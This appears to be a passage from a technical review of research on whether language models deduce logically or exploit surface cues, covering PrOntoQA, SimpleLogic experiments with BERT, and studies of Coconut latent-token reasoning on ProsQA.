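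score(s) = exp( (1/|s|) Σⱼ log p(sⱼ | s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁) )

Here |s| is the number of tokens and sⱼ is the j-th token. They added up the scores of all samples that expressed the same proof and chose the proof with the highest total. Valid proof accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.545 without sampling.

The samples suggest why this didn't help. On a question about whether Polly is angry, the correct proof had an average log probability of −0.047 per token, while a wrong proof had −0.022, which is more probable. The wrong proof goes past the kind that is angry, continues up the chain and then invents the rule "Rompuses are not angry". It probably had the higher total probability too, so its higher score probably wasn't just an effect of averaging, which can favour long, repetitive answers. It was about one and a half times as long as the correct proof (17 sentences to 11), but its average was less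 than half as far from zero. From cases like this, Saparov and He concluded that looking harder for the model's most probable proof would not fix its planning.

The same sample shows how a model that has strayed from the proof can still reach the right conclusion by chance. If it had invented "Rompuses are angry" instead, it would have concluded that Polly is angry, and the proof would have counted as correct under valid proof accuracy.

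In the second attempt, Saparov and He changed the worked examples. Every example in the main experiment went directly to the answer, so none showed what to do after a wrong turn. The new examples used depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then goes back to try another. Valid proof accuracy on 100 questions was 0.55.

Neither result differs significantly from 0.545. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the tests rule out a large improvement but not a modest one.

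Later work leaves it unclear how much training or outside help can improve models' ability to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the two researchers and several colleagues trained small transformers directly on traces of depth-first search. The models could learn the task, but they struggled more as the graphs they searched got larger, and adding parameters did not make learning easier.

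In the LLaMA-33B experiment, the model chose a rule, worked out the next fact and judged how useful the step was, while a separate program kept track of the branches and could return to an earlier one. After 20 rounds of search per question, proof accuracy rose from 64.8% to 78.8% and label accuracy from 87.8% to 94.2%. This fits the view that choosing a route was a large part of the difficulty, at least for that model and with real-world knowledge available. But the benefit may not carry over to newer models. Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* that tree search underperformed on PrOntoQA.

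### Why the authors called the model a greedy reasoner

Saparov and He concluded that text-davinci-002 can reason but does so greedily, meaning that it takes whatever step looks good now without comparing where the alternatives lead. The two claims are compatible because making a valid step and planning which steps to make are different abilities.

The claim that text-davinci-002 can reason rests on its valid steps. It drew correct conclusions about invented kinds, which is good evidence that it had at least a sentence schema for modus ponens and could put new words into it. It also did a little more than copy the examples, since it occasionally skipped a step, though the examples never did. It is harder to say whether the model applied the rule because of its logical form. The prompts demonstrated the same sentence patterns eight times, no experiment used unfamiliar wording, and many of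 the valid steps only repeated the question.

The word "greedy" describes how the model searches for a proof. The evidence is that the best model's first mistake was usually to take a valid step down the wrong branch when several steps were possible, and that it often failed to return to the correct proof. The drop in accuracy with reversed sentence order could come from how the model makes each step or from how it searches. It may rely on a schema that depends on sentence order, or it may be poor at finding the next relevant rule. Reversing the order would not affect a solver that applied modus ponens by form and searched well.

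*Can LLaMa Reason?* reported much the same pattern of errors and answered its title's question with a "weak no". It argued that Platypus copied surface similarities between proofs and did not seem to represent more complex relationships between the rules.

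## Shortcuts that give the right answer without deduction

Text-davinci-002 wrote out its mistakes about Alex and Polly, so a program could grade them. A model can also reach the right label by a shortcut, such as a surface cue that remains even when the words are invented. While building PrOntoQA, Saparov and He found that text-davinci-002 predicted the labels almost perfectly when the questions had no distractors.

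### One question with and without its distractor

The question about Polly has 17 rules and the fact that Polly is an impus, and it asks whether Polly is angry. Deduction takes five hops, from impus to zumpus, numpus, tumpus and yumpus, and then to "angry". But without the distractor, only one of the remaining 16 rules mentions anger, "Each yumpus is angry". A solver can search for the word, see no "not" beside it and answer "True" without working out that Polly is a yumpus. This shortcut works on every question the generator produces without distractors, because the queried property appears in exactly one rule and the named individual always falls under that rule.

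The distractor is "Dumpuses are not angry". The word search now finds one rule with the property and another with its negation, so it can't determine the answer. To make this sentence, the generator invents a kind with no link to the rest of the ontology and gives it the opposite property. It then inserts the sentence at a random place.

Adding the distractor should not lower the score of a solver that deduces, because no rule leads from Polly to dumpuses. Text-davinci-002's score apparently fell a lot. With distractors, it proved only a little over half of the five-hop questions in top-down order. Saparov and He don't break down the results without distractors by length, but the score there was almost perfect, so the model is unlikely to have failed that often. It was probably using the word search or something close to it.

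The distractor also provides a subtler cue. Its kind is unconnected to the others, so the kind's name appears only in that sentence. In Polly's question, dumpuses are mentioned once and yumpuses three times. In Alex's question, the distractor's kind is mentioned once and the kind that settles the answer three times. A solver could therefore compare the two rules about the property and pick the one whose kind also appears elsewhere. Text-davinci-002 evidently didn't do this reliably, or it would have handled five-hop questions. A model trained on thousands of PrOntoQA questions is much more likely to find the cue.

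### SimpleLogic and what the network could do in principle

Earlier in 2022, Zhang and colleagues had studied shortcuts in a model with that much training. Their SimpleLogic questions use ordinary adjectives instead of invented nouns, but the program that writes the rules picks the adjectives at random from a list of 150, so their meanings don't help in answering. One such rule is that anyone who is fancy and helpless is frantic.

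Each question lists facts about a person called Alice, then rules, then a query. A rule has the form

A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B

where ∧ means "and" and n is 1, 2 or 3. A question uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules. Its depth, from 0 to 6, is the number of steps in the shallowest proof or, if there is no proof, a measure of how far a solver must search before giving up. "False" means only that the query has no proof. In PrOntoQA it means that the opposite follows.

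One of their questions is whether Alice is disgusted, given 36 rules and the single fact that Alice is frail. Forward chaining derives that Alice is helpless and broad-minded, then impatient, then long, and then nothing new. Three rules could prove "disgusted", but they require Alice to be blushing, frantic or fancy, and none of these can be derived, so the answer is "False".

Zhang and colleagues worked with BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once and, after fine-tuning, assigns it a label. They began by ruling out one excuse for failure, that the network is too small. Their proof that a transformer can carry out forward chaining shows that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic question needing at most n − 2 steps. It constructs the parameters:

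1. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for premises and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the adjective and a truth value. Dummy premises that are always true fill any empty slots, and a fact becomes a rule with nothing but dummies. The query Q goes in as the rule Q → Q.
2. In each later layer, attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text) lets every premise find conclusions with the same code and copy their truth value. A premise that some rule or fact has already proved ends up with a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other premise with a value between 0 and 0.2.
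3. The rest of the layer adds the three premise values to get S and sets the conclusion's truth value to R = 10[ReLU(S − 2.3) − ReLU(S − 2.4)], where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three proved premises give S of at least 2.4, so R is 1. With one premise missing, S is at most 2.2 and R is 0.
4. The last layer also performs a step and reads off the truth value of the query.

Steps 2 and 3 together are one round of forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues programmed this network with 12 layers, as in the standard BERT, and it solved every question up to depth 10. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

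### Two ways of drawing the same questions

The researchers needed a way to sample questions for training BERT. Giving every possible question an equal chance would have been useless, since over 99.99% of the sampled questions would have had 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so they used two other methods.

Rule-Priority picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and picks a query. It then computes the label by forward chaining.

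Label-Priority first assigns each adjective a label, true or false, and then generates rules consistent with those labels. It arranges the adjectives in levels and gives each one above the bottom level a rule whose premises come from the level below and have the same label as the adjective. It then adds random rules, excluding any whose premises are all true but whose conclusion is false. The facts are the true adjectives in the bottom level.

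Either method can produce any question in the problem space. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 questions with each method, 80,000 per depth, and trained BERT models on each set and on a mixture of the two. They also tested the model trained on the mixture on a variant of Label-Priority whose questions tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives the percentage of questions labeled correctly at each depth.

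| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
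| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant of Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT was nearly perfect on questions generated by the same method as its training data, but its accuracy on questions from a different method fell to 57.3% at depth 6, and to 53.0% at depth 2 when the training and test methods were swapped. Training on both methods did not solve the problem, because accuracy fell again, to 55.2%, after a modest change to the Label-Priority method.

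### Why counting rules works

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call statistical features, which are simple statistics of a question that correlate with its label. Their main example is the number of rules, since extra rules can only make a query easier to prove. The label is "True" for 49.9% of Rule-Priority questions with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Any dataset will have this correlation unless someone works to remove it, so it does not come from a careless choice by the designers.

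Other features are less obvious. Rules with three premises are harder to trigger than rules with one, so a question with longer rules is less likely to have a provable query. They measure this by a branching factor:

(number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

Even a carefully balanced dataset can contain a shortcut. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, point out that unprovable questions are usually balanced by depth, measured as how far a solver must search backwards from the query. Most of those questions are shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so a model can use shallowness as a cue that the answer is "False".

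They also calculated how strongly various features correlate with the label under each sampling method. The ratio of rules to facts has a correlation of −0.14 with "True" in Rule-Priority questions and +0.44 in Label-Priority questions. If a model learned to use this ratio from one set, the ratio would push its predictions toward the wrong label on the other. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation well.

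To test whether BERT uses the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten times as many Rule-Priority questions as they needed and discarded most of them, so that about half the questions at each rule count up to 80 were "True". BERT trained on the ordinary questions scored 95.5% on ordinary questions at depth 6 but 88.3% on balanced ones. They argue that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop. This claim is slightly too strong, because balancing also keeps many more of the rare questions with 80 rules and no proof, which may be harder for any solver because they contain so many near-proofs. Training on the balanced questions raised accuracy on Label-Priority questions at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, which closes only about a quarter of the gap to the model trained on Label-Priority.

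Removing every such feature this way quickly becomes too expensive. Suppose a share p of the questions with some feature are "True", with p above one half. To keep the same number of questions but make half of them "False", a tester has to generate k times as many, where

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

For Rule-Priority questions with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5.5. If the tester also fixes the branching factor within a narrow range, p rises to 0.975 and k to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises p to 0.991 and k to 55.6. Each added feature makes the label easier to guess and counterexamples rarer, and the tester has to think of the feature first.

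Vompa and Tammet use a more efficient method that edits questions instead of discarding them. To make an unprovable query provable, for example, they add one rule that completes a proof and remove another with the same conclusion. The two versions have opposite labels and nearly the same statistics. In the combined Rule-Priority data, the correlation between label and rule count fell from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation between label and the number of rules that conclude with the queried adjective fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.486 to 0.131. Vompa and Tammet also warn that a model might learn to tell edited questions from originals and apply the old cues to the originals.

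### Does failure on other questions show that a model can't reason?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that BERT has not learned to reason. A model that applied the rules by their form would have done equally well under either sampling method.

Questions of the same depth can differ in difficulty, and a solver that follows the rules but sometimes makes mistakes would do worse on the harder set. This may explain why accuracy falls from 99.3% to 96.0% to 90.4% for the model trained on Rule-Priority, but it can't explain how the model trained on Label-Priority does on Rule-Priority questions. At depth 2, that model gets 53.0% of them right, close to chance, while the model trained on Rule-Priority gets 99.7%. The Label-Priority model's accuracy then rises with depth, whereas accumulating mistakes would make it fall. It also gets only 66.9% at depth 1, so it can't reliably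 carry out even a single step on questions from the set it wasn't trained on.

For this BERT, the inference is sound if "learned to reason" means having a procedure that works across the problem space. It is less convincing as a claim that BERT learned no deduction at all, because the model trained on Rule-Priority transferred almost perfectly up to depth 2. That model could have been applying rules to shallow questions and using statistics for deep ones.

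The result also doesn't show that training on examples must fail. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority questions. The training data included edited pairs and written proofs, and a tag on every word marked its logical role. An eight-layer model that had to answer without writing out the steps still scored 97% on Rule-Priority questions at depth 5 but only 69% on Label-Priority ones. As they increased the number of layers to 128, answering directly became about as accurate on Label-Priority questions as writing out the steps, up to the greatest depth in training. So at least part of the transfer failure came from having too few layers and from the form of the training. However, the tags made the task easier because the models didn't have to work out which words were premises.

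### Repeating the test on large models

Saparov and He doubted that the BERT result applied to large language models, because BERT wrote no steps. Steps let a model spread a proof over many rounds of computation, so the number of layers no longer limits the proof's length. BERT had also trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from one generator, whereas nobody is known to have trained a model such as Qwen specifically on Rule-Priority questions. A tester can therefore compare Qwen's scores on the two sets but can't repeat the experiment of training on one and testing on the other.

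Vompa and Tammet made that comparison with open models of about 30 billion parameters, on questions up to depth 6. When the models wrote out their steps, the best one, Qwen 3, stayed above 90% accuracy on both sets. When they had to answer immediately, accuracy fell to about 50% on Label-Priority questions from depth 2 onwards, and below 70% on Rule-Priority questions beyond depth 2.

Statistical features can't easily explain Qwen's result with written steps. Correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 can't by themselves give 90% accuracy, and several of them change sign between the two sets. But the prompt told the models to use forward chaining, explained when a rule applies and showed a sample step. Qwen could follow a procedure it was given, but it's unclear whether it would have chosen that procedure unprompted.

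*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) used similar questions up to depth 11, with either ordinary adjectives or strings of random characters, so that Batman might be "a#d}" instead of kind. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered every question correctly in both versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words and about 65% with random strings. A model that follows rules should not show such a drop when only the names change. Claude may also have had trouble reading or copying the strings accurately. If a model still gave no usable answer after five retries, Roy and colleagues recorded the answer as "False", which would have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to logic.

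They also fine-tuned four small models on 40,000 questions in ordinary words, up to depth 7. These models scored 71% to 76% on the ordinary vocabulary and 53% to 61% on the random strings, which is much closer to the 2022 BERT result.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues instead that large models share the weakness. It reports that their written reasoning degrades sharply when the task, length or format moves away from the training data, and that greater capacity has limited benefit. But a change of task is a harsher test than a change of sampling method, since a solver could have a correct procedure for one task and none for another. GPT-5's perfect score at depth 11 is also hard to reconcile with a general claim that written reasoning is a mirage.

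*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) attributes genuine logical ability to models fine-tuned on written proofs, but suggests that shallow pattern matching may account for some of their success on shorter questions. The models' accuracy was about 10% lower on questions needing 16 to 19 steps, a range absent from training, than on questions needing 12 to 15. Errors accumulating over the extra steps could explain a drop of that size without pattern matching. A model that gets each step right 97.4% of the time would lose about a tenth of its accuracy over four extra steps.

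Researchers therefore need to retest the 2022 inference for each large model and each way of answering. The best models that wrote out their steps have mostly passed such tests on SimpleLogic questions.

### High scores on PrOntoQA without any steps

A small model can do well on PrOntoQA without writing out its reasoning. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer the questions directly, and it got 93.8% right. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, repeated the training and got 87.9% with GPT-2 and 99.8% with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. They also trained a GPT-2 on a mix of direct answers, written steps and latent tokens (internal vectors that replace written steps), and it scored 100% when answering directly.

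These scores don't prove that the models use a shortcut. GPT-2 has 12 layers and the questions take about five hops, so the model could conceivably do the deduction inside the network. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every question in this version of PrOntoQA, in which the chains have side branches, can be solved without searching, by choosing at each fork the kind that itself leads to the most further kinds. Choosing the kind that the question mentions most often gives the same result.

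In their example, the question is whether Max is not wooden. Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and each kind on the way to the answer has two possible next steps. Counting mentions identifies the correct step each time.

| Position | Kind on the correct path | Other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Max | vumpus (4 mentions) | lorpus (3) |
| Vumpus | brimpus (4) | lempus (2) |
| Brimpus | grimpus (4) | zumpus (2) |
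| Grimpus | shumpus (4) | rompus (2) |
| Shumpus | numpus (4) | gorpus (2) |

Numpuses are not wooden, so the answer is "True". The counts come out this way because the wrong branches end almost immediately, so the question contains few statements about the kinds on them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe this as something a model could exploit instead of learning to search or to reason logically. It does remove the need to search, but the model still has to move from Max to vumpus to brimpus and so on, applying a rule at each step to what it has just established about Max. A model that took this route would therefore still be doing modus ponens.

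The distractor leaves a cue that a solver can use without a chain of deductions. Only two rules in the question mention "wooden", one about numpuses and one about yumpuses. Numpuses appear four times and yumpuses once. A solver that picks the rule about the more frequent kind gets "True" without looking at what Max is.

Nobody has shown that GPT-2 uses either method. Both would give the right answer to this question, and the path-following method would solve the whole dataset, so a GPT-2 that scores 88% or 94% is either applying such a method imperfectly or doing something else. A tester could check for counting by adding useless rules about yumpuses and about the kinds on dead-end branches until the counts no longer favoured the right answer. A model that deduces should keep most of its score after this change, unlike a model that counts.

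## ProsQA and the claim that models search in hidden steps

A model can score well on PrOntoQA without being able to search. In December 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced a harder dataset, ProsQA (Proof with Search Question-Answering), and a way to train models to work without writing out their steps. A GPT-2 trained this way got 97.0% of ProsQA questions right, compared with 77.5% for one that wrote out its steps. Hao and colleagues concluded that the first model was exploring many paths at once in its internal vectors. Other researchers found in 2026 that the model answered just as well without those vectors.

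### Two options and many dead ends

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) give a short question in the ProsQA style. Every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple? The route through wug shows that Rex is a blicket, and the route through zug reaches neither answer.

Real ProsQA questions are much larger. On average they have 23 names and kinds joined by 36 statements, and the shortest proof takes three to six steps. The ProsQA papers count the opening fact, such as "Rex is a dax", as a step. One question in Hao and colleagues' paper asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, and no rule applies to dumpuses. Terpuses are fompuses, gerpuses, brimpuses and lorpuses. Lorpuses are a dead end, and fompuses lead only to yerpuses. Brimpuses are lempuses, so Tom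 is a lempus. The path through gerpuses leads to the same answer but takes more steps.

In ProsQA, the wrong option can also be proved, but for a different person. The program that builds the questions starts with two points, one for the person in the query and one for another person, and adds kinds one at a time. It prevents the first person from belonging to about a third of the new kinds, and the second person from belonging to another third. It is also more likely to attach new kinds deep in the network, which makes proofs longer. The right option is a kind that only the first person belongs to, and the wrong option is one that only the second belongs to. Alex and Davis are both scrompuses in the question about Tom, so a solver can't reject "scrompus" for being unconnected to everything else, as it could with the distractor's kind in PrOntoQA.

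### Replacing written steps with latent tokens

The training method is called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. A language model normally picks a token and takes that token's vector as its next input. In latent mode, a model trained with Coconut doesn't pick a token, and instead takes its own last internal vector, h, as the next input, called a latent token. Because h doesn't have to stand for a single token, it could in principle hold several candidate steps at once, which researchers call superposition.

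The model first learns to write out full proofs. Training then replaces the written steps with latent tokens, one per stage, starting from the beginning of the proof. For the question about Tom, the targets look like this:

| Stage | What comes after the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 1 | One latent token. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
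| 2 | Two latent tokens. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 3 | Three latent tokens. Tom is a lempus. |

Training has six such stages because the longest proofs have six steps, and by the end the model gets six latent tokens on every question. Training only scores the text after the latent tokens, so the first latent token only has to help the model predict that text and doesn't have to represent "Tom is a terpus".

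### The evidence for a breadth-first search

Breadth-first search is forward chaining done one level at a time. It first collects every kind that Tom belongs to directly, then every kind one step further on, and so on. If F₀ contains only the starting point r, each later level is

F₀ = {r}, F_{d+1} = {v : some u in F_d has a rule leading to v}

For Tom, F₁ is terpus and dumpus. F₂ is fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, and F₃ contains lempus, so the search has found the answer. The search never has to choose a single branch to follow, which is the step where text-davinci-002 went wrong in 2022.

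Hao and colleagues had several reasons to think that Coconut worked like this. First, they varied when the trained model had to switch from latent tokens to writing. The more latent tokens it used before switching, the more often it was right, and the less often it invented rules or proved something irrelevant. In one example, the GPT-2 trained to write its steps reached a dead end and made up the rule "Every yumpus is a rempus", much as text-davinci-002 had made up a rule about numpuses. Coconut with two latent tokens solved the same question.

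They also looked at which kind the model would write next after each latent token. In that example, Alex belonged directly to four kinds. After one latent token, the model gave "lempus", one of the four, the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through a different one of the four. A greedy solver would have continued from lempus. Across the test set, the probability was more spread out after the first latent token than after the second, which fits a search that begins broadly and narrows. The model's estimates were also sharper for kinds near the end of a branch, where less remained to explore.

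But the paper's own comparisons already gave reason to doubt the search interpretation. Hao and colleagues trained one GPT-2 through the same stages without latent tokens, and it scored 95.5%. Another, with fixed filler tokens in place of the latent ones, scored 96.6%, within the error margin of Coconut's 97.0%. When they kept the latent tokens but dropped the stages, accuracy fell to 76.1%, about the same as a model trained to answer immediately (76.7%). So the gain came from the staged training. Hao and colleagues noted that computational capacity might not be the bottleneck on this task, but they kept the search interpretation.

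### Taking the latent tokens away

If the model searches in its latent tokens, ending them early should make its answers worse. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends latent mode after 0 to 5 latent tokens and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. On ProsQA, the Coconut GPT-2 needed none of the tokens to reach its final answer, while a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning needed about 98% of its steps before its answer stopped changing. Replacing each latent token with the average for its position, which removes any information specific to the question, changed Coconut's accuracy by 0.0 points.

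Comparing Coconut with a model trained only on questions and answers is also unfair, because Coconut's training included worked proofs. The models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained on a mix of all three formats allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | At once | After latent tokens | After written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |

With the training data equal, the latent tokens added nothing. When these models answered immediately, they could still benefit from parameters shaped by the latent training. But the GPT-2 that went through the training stages without latent tokens still scored 95.5%, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation.

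Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent tokens from four fine-tuned models, from 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities of the two options. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point, and GPT-2 stayed at 99.0%. They also tracked the model's most probable output at each latent token. In a model that writes its steps, this is the next kind on the path until the last step, when it becomes the final answer. In Coconut, it was the final answer from the start. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise report that the top candidate in the original search analysis was usually the model's final answer.

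The search-like pattern also appeared in a model without recurrence. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared Coconut with a GPT-2 trained through the same stages on filler tokens, whose input vectors are the same for every question. Both models gave rising probability to kinds that lead to the answer. A Coconut model trained on the stages in scrambled order showed the reverse, though it still fed its vectors back as input. The pattern therefore follows the training schedule more closely than it follows the latent tokens.

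They then measured where the answer came from. They ran the model on one question, ran it again on a second question with a different answer, and copied vectors from the first run into the second at chosen positions. The measure of recovery was

1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the first run, with the copied vectors (patched) and without them (corrupted). A value of 1 means full recovery of the first output and 0 means none. Copying vectors at the positions of the question's own words restored much of the output. Copying the latent tokens restored none of it.

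These methods can detect useful latent tokens when a model has them. Aswal and colleagues found that removing latent tokens cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% on grade-school arithmetic problems, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA, so the result depends on the task. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent tokens between multiple-choice general-knowledge questions in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy barely changed, whereas swapping written steps cut it by 19 to 50 points.

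### Training that makes the latent tokens matter

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tried to make GPT-2 depend on its latent tokens by making two changes to Coconut's training. In the original scheme, the model trains only on the current stage's format and can lose the ability to continue from a half-finished proof, so they kept mixing in examples from earlier stages. At stage k, the share of examples from stage i was proportional to i + 1. In the early stages, they also had the model predict only the next step instead of the whole remaining proof and the answer, which trained it less to go straight from the question to the answer.

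To test the result, they added random noise to the latent tokens just before the model answered. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each of 768 dimensions, so a typical noise vector was more than 100 times as long as the latent token it was added to.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Earlier stages mixed in | 97.4% | 94.8% |
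| Next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

A different table in the paper gives 89.0% for the original Coconut with noise, still far above 4.4%. Only the two changes together made the latent tokens matter, and they lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points.

Cui and colleagues interpret the fall to 4.4% as a sign that the model no longer bypasses its latent reasoning. The fall does show that the answer now depends on the latent tokens, but not that they contain the steps of a proof. A model that had only lost its reasoning should still guess right about half the time, because the question names two options. A score of 4.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from naming either option in most cases. Replacing the latent tokens with averages, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, would be a better test, because it removes the information without overwhelming the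 network with noise.

Latent tokens also matter in models trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. Removing the latent tokens lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. The comparison with the fine-tuned models is imperfect because the training was different. In training, these models had to name the i-th kind on the path when given i latent tokens, so they had no practice at giving the final answer without latent tokens. The size of the drop also varies between runs, and three more models of the same size averaged 96.0% with latent tokens and 30.9% without.

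The contents of the latent tokens are better evidence of search. In the two-layer models, probability was split between the next kind on the path and its wrong neighbours, and the most probable kind changed from step to step, as expected in a breadth-first search. Such models are sensitive to the number of layers, though. In *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a theoretical study co-written by Hao, accuracy was 98.8% with two layers and 67.4% with twelve.

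In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) make the strongest case that a model can search in latent tokens. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 ProsQA-style questions with proofs of three to six steps. Two versions used latent tokens, and neither was trained on written proofs. Those two were the most accurate on proofs of seven to twelve steps, and the version that wrote its steps was the least accurate.

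One of the latent versions had to answer using only its six latent tokens, without access to the question. Cheng and Zhang paired each question with a copy in which the endings of two rules were swapped, making the other option correct. They then ran the original question but inserted one latent token from the copy. Inserting an early token was enough to switch the answer if the swapped rules were near the start of the proof, but only later tokens worked if the rules were further along. When the swap was at step four of an eight-step proof, inserting a token raised the share of switched answers by up to 69.9 percentage points.

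A forward search should produce this pattern, except that each token seems to cover more than one step. The pattern was weaker in the latent version closer to Coconut, which still had access to the question while answering. So the search Hao and colleagues described is possible, but a network that can get the answer directly from the question may not learn to rely on it.

### Deduction while reading, or a surface cue

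The fine-tuned models have their answer before the first latent token, so they do any work while reading the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this a shortcut. The models do bypass the latent tokens, but they may still deduce the answer. As on PrOntoQA, GPT-2 could be doing forward chaining inside its layers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave open the possibility that it searches while processing the question, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test for this.

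The model could also be using a surface cue in ProsQA. Cheng and Zhang noticed that the right option tends to have fewer rules leading to it than the wrong one, because of how the program builds the network. A solver could count the sentences ending in "lempus" and "scrompus" and choose the word with fewer. To test whether models did this, Cheng and Zhang took one or two rules that played no part in the proof and redirected them to the right or wrong option, which left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy shifted a lot for the version that answered at once and for one that used filler tokens, but much less for the latent versions. The version that wrote its steps hardly reacted to this cue but used a similar one to choose its first step.

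Those were small models trained from scratch, so the result doesn't directly explain the fine-tuned GPT-2. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested that model with a different kind of edit. They changed one rule so that the right option became wrong and the wrong one right, and checked the new answer with a search program. This worked for 405 of the 500 test questions. The other 95 had spare routes to the original answer. They then measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly also got the edited one right:

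| GPT-2 trained to | Share of edits followed |
|---|---|
| Write its steps | 72.5% |
| Use latent tokens (Coconut) | 16.6% |
| Answer at once | 0.3% |

A model that works out the answer from the rules, whether in writing, in latent tokens or while reading, should update its answer after nearly all of these edits. Coconut usually kept its old answer. The model that wrote out its steps scored lower on the ordinary test but responded far better to changes in the rules.

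Over the second and third stages of training, Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of edits it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. On 345 questions for which Jin and colleagues made both kinds of edit, it was right 96.8% of the time when the edit preserved the answer and 20.9% when the edit reversed it, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain its errors.

A score of 20.9% with two options is much worse than guessing, which suggests that something in the edited questions still favored the old answer. The counting cue may explain this. If the rule "Every brimpus is a lempus" in Tom's question becomes "Every brimpus is a scrompus", Tom is now a scrompus and not a lempus. But two rules now lead to scrompus and none lead to lempus, so a solver that prefers the option with fewer rules will choose "lempus" more confidently than before. If most of the edits changed the counts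 in this way, a model that relied on the cue would get most of the edited questions wrong.

This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned Coconut model doesn't reliably deduce its answers, even while reading. It may still do some deduction that the cue overrides when the two conflict. Separating deduction from counting requires questions that reverse the answer without changing the counts. Cheng and Zhang's paired questions do that, because when two rules exchange endings, every kind keeps the same number of rules leading to it and away from it. A model should switch its answer on these pairs if it deduces, but the counts alone give it no basis for switching. Cheng and Zhang used the pairs on their own small models, not on the fine-tuned GPT-2 behind the original claim.

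## Whether the meaning of the words still affects the answer

Jin and colleagues changed the rules of a ProsQA question, kept its words and checked whether the model's answer changed. The reverse test changes the words and keeps the logic. A solver that judges an argument by its form should give the same answer to both versions. A content effect is a change in the answer caused by what the words mean or by how believable the conclusion sounds.

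This is Højer's transformation-invariance applied to one kind of change, the consistent replacement of content words. A solver that passes may still have only a sentence schema. The replacement must not merge two words into one, as can happen in translation. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes a French question that used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine". The premise that every dog is a canine became "every chien is a chien", so the French argument no longer had the form of the English one.

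### True, false and fictional ontologies

In the 2022 experiment by Saparov and He, text-davinci-002 did much better with true ontologies than with fictional or false ones. With true ontologies, its accuracy also did not drop when proofs lengthened from three hops to five.

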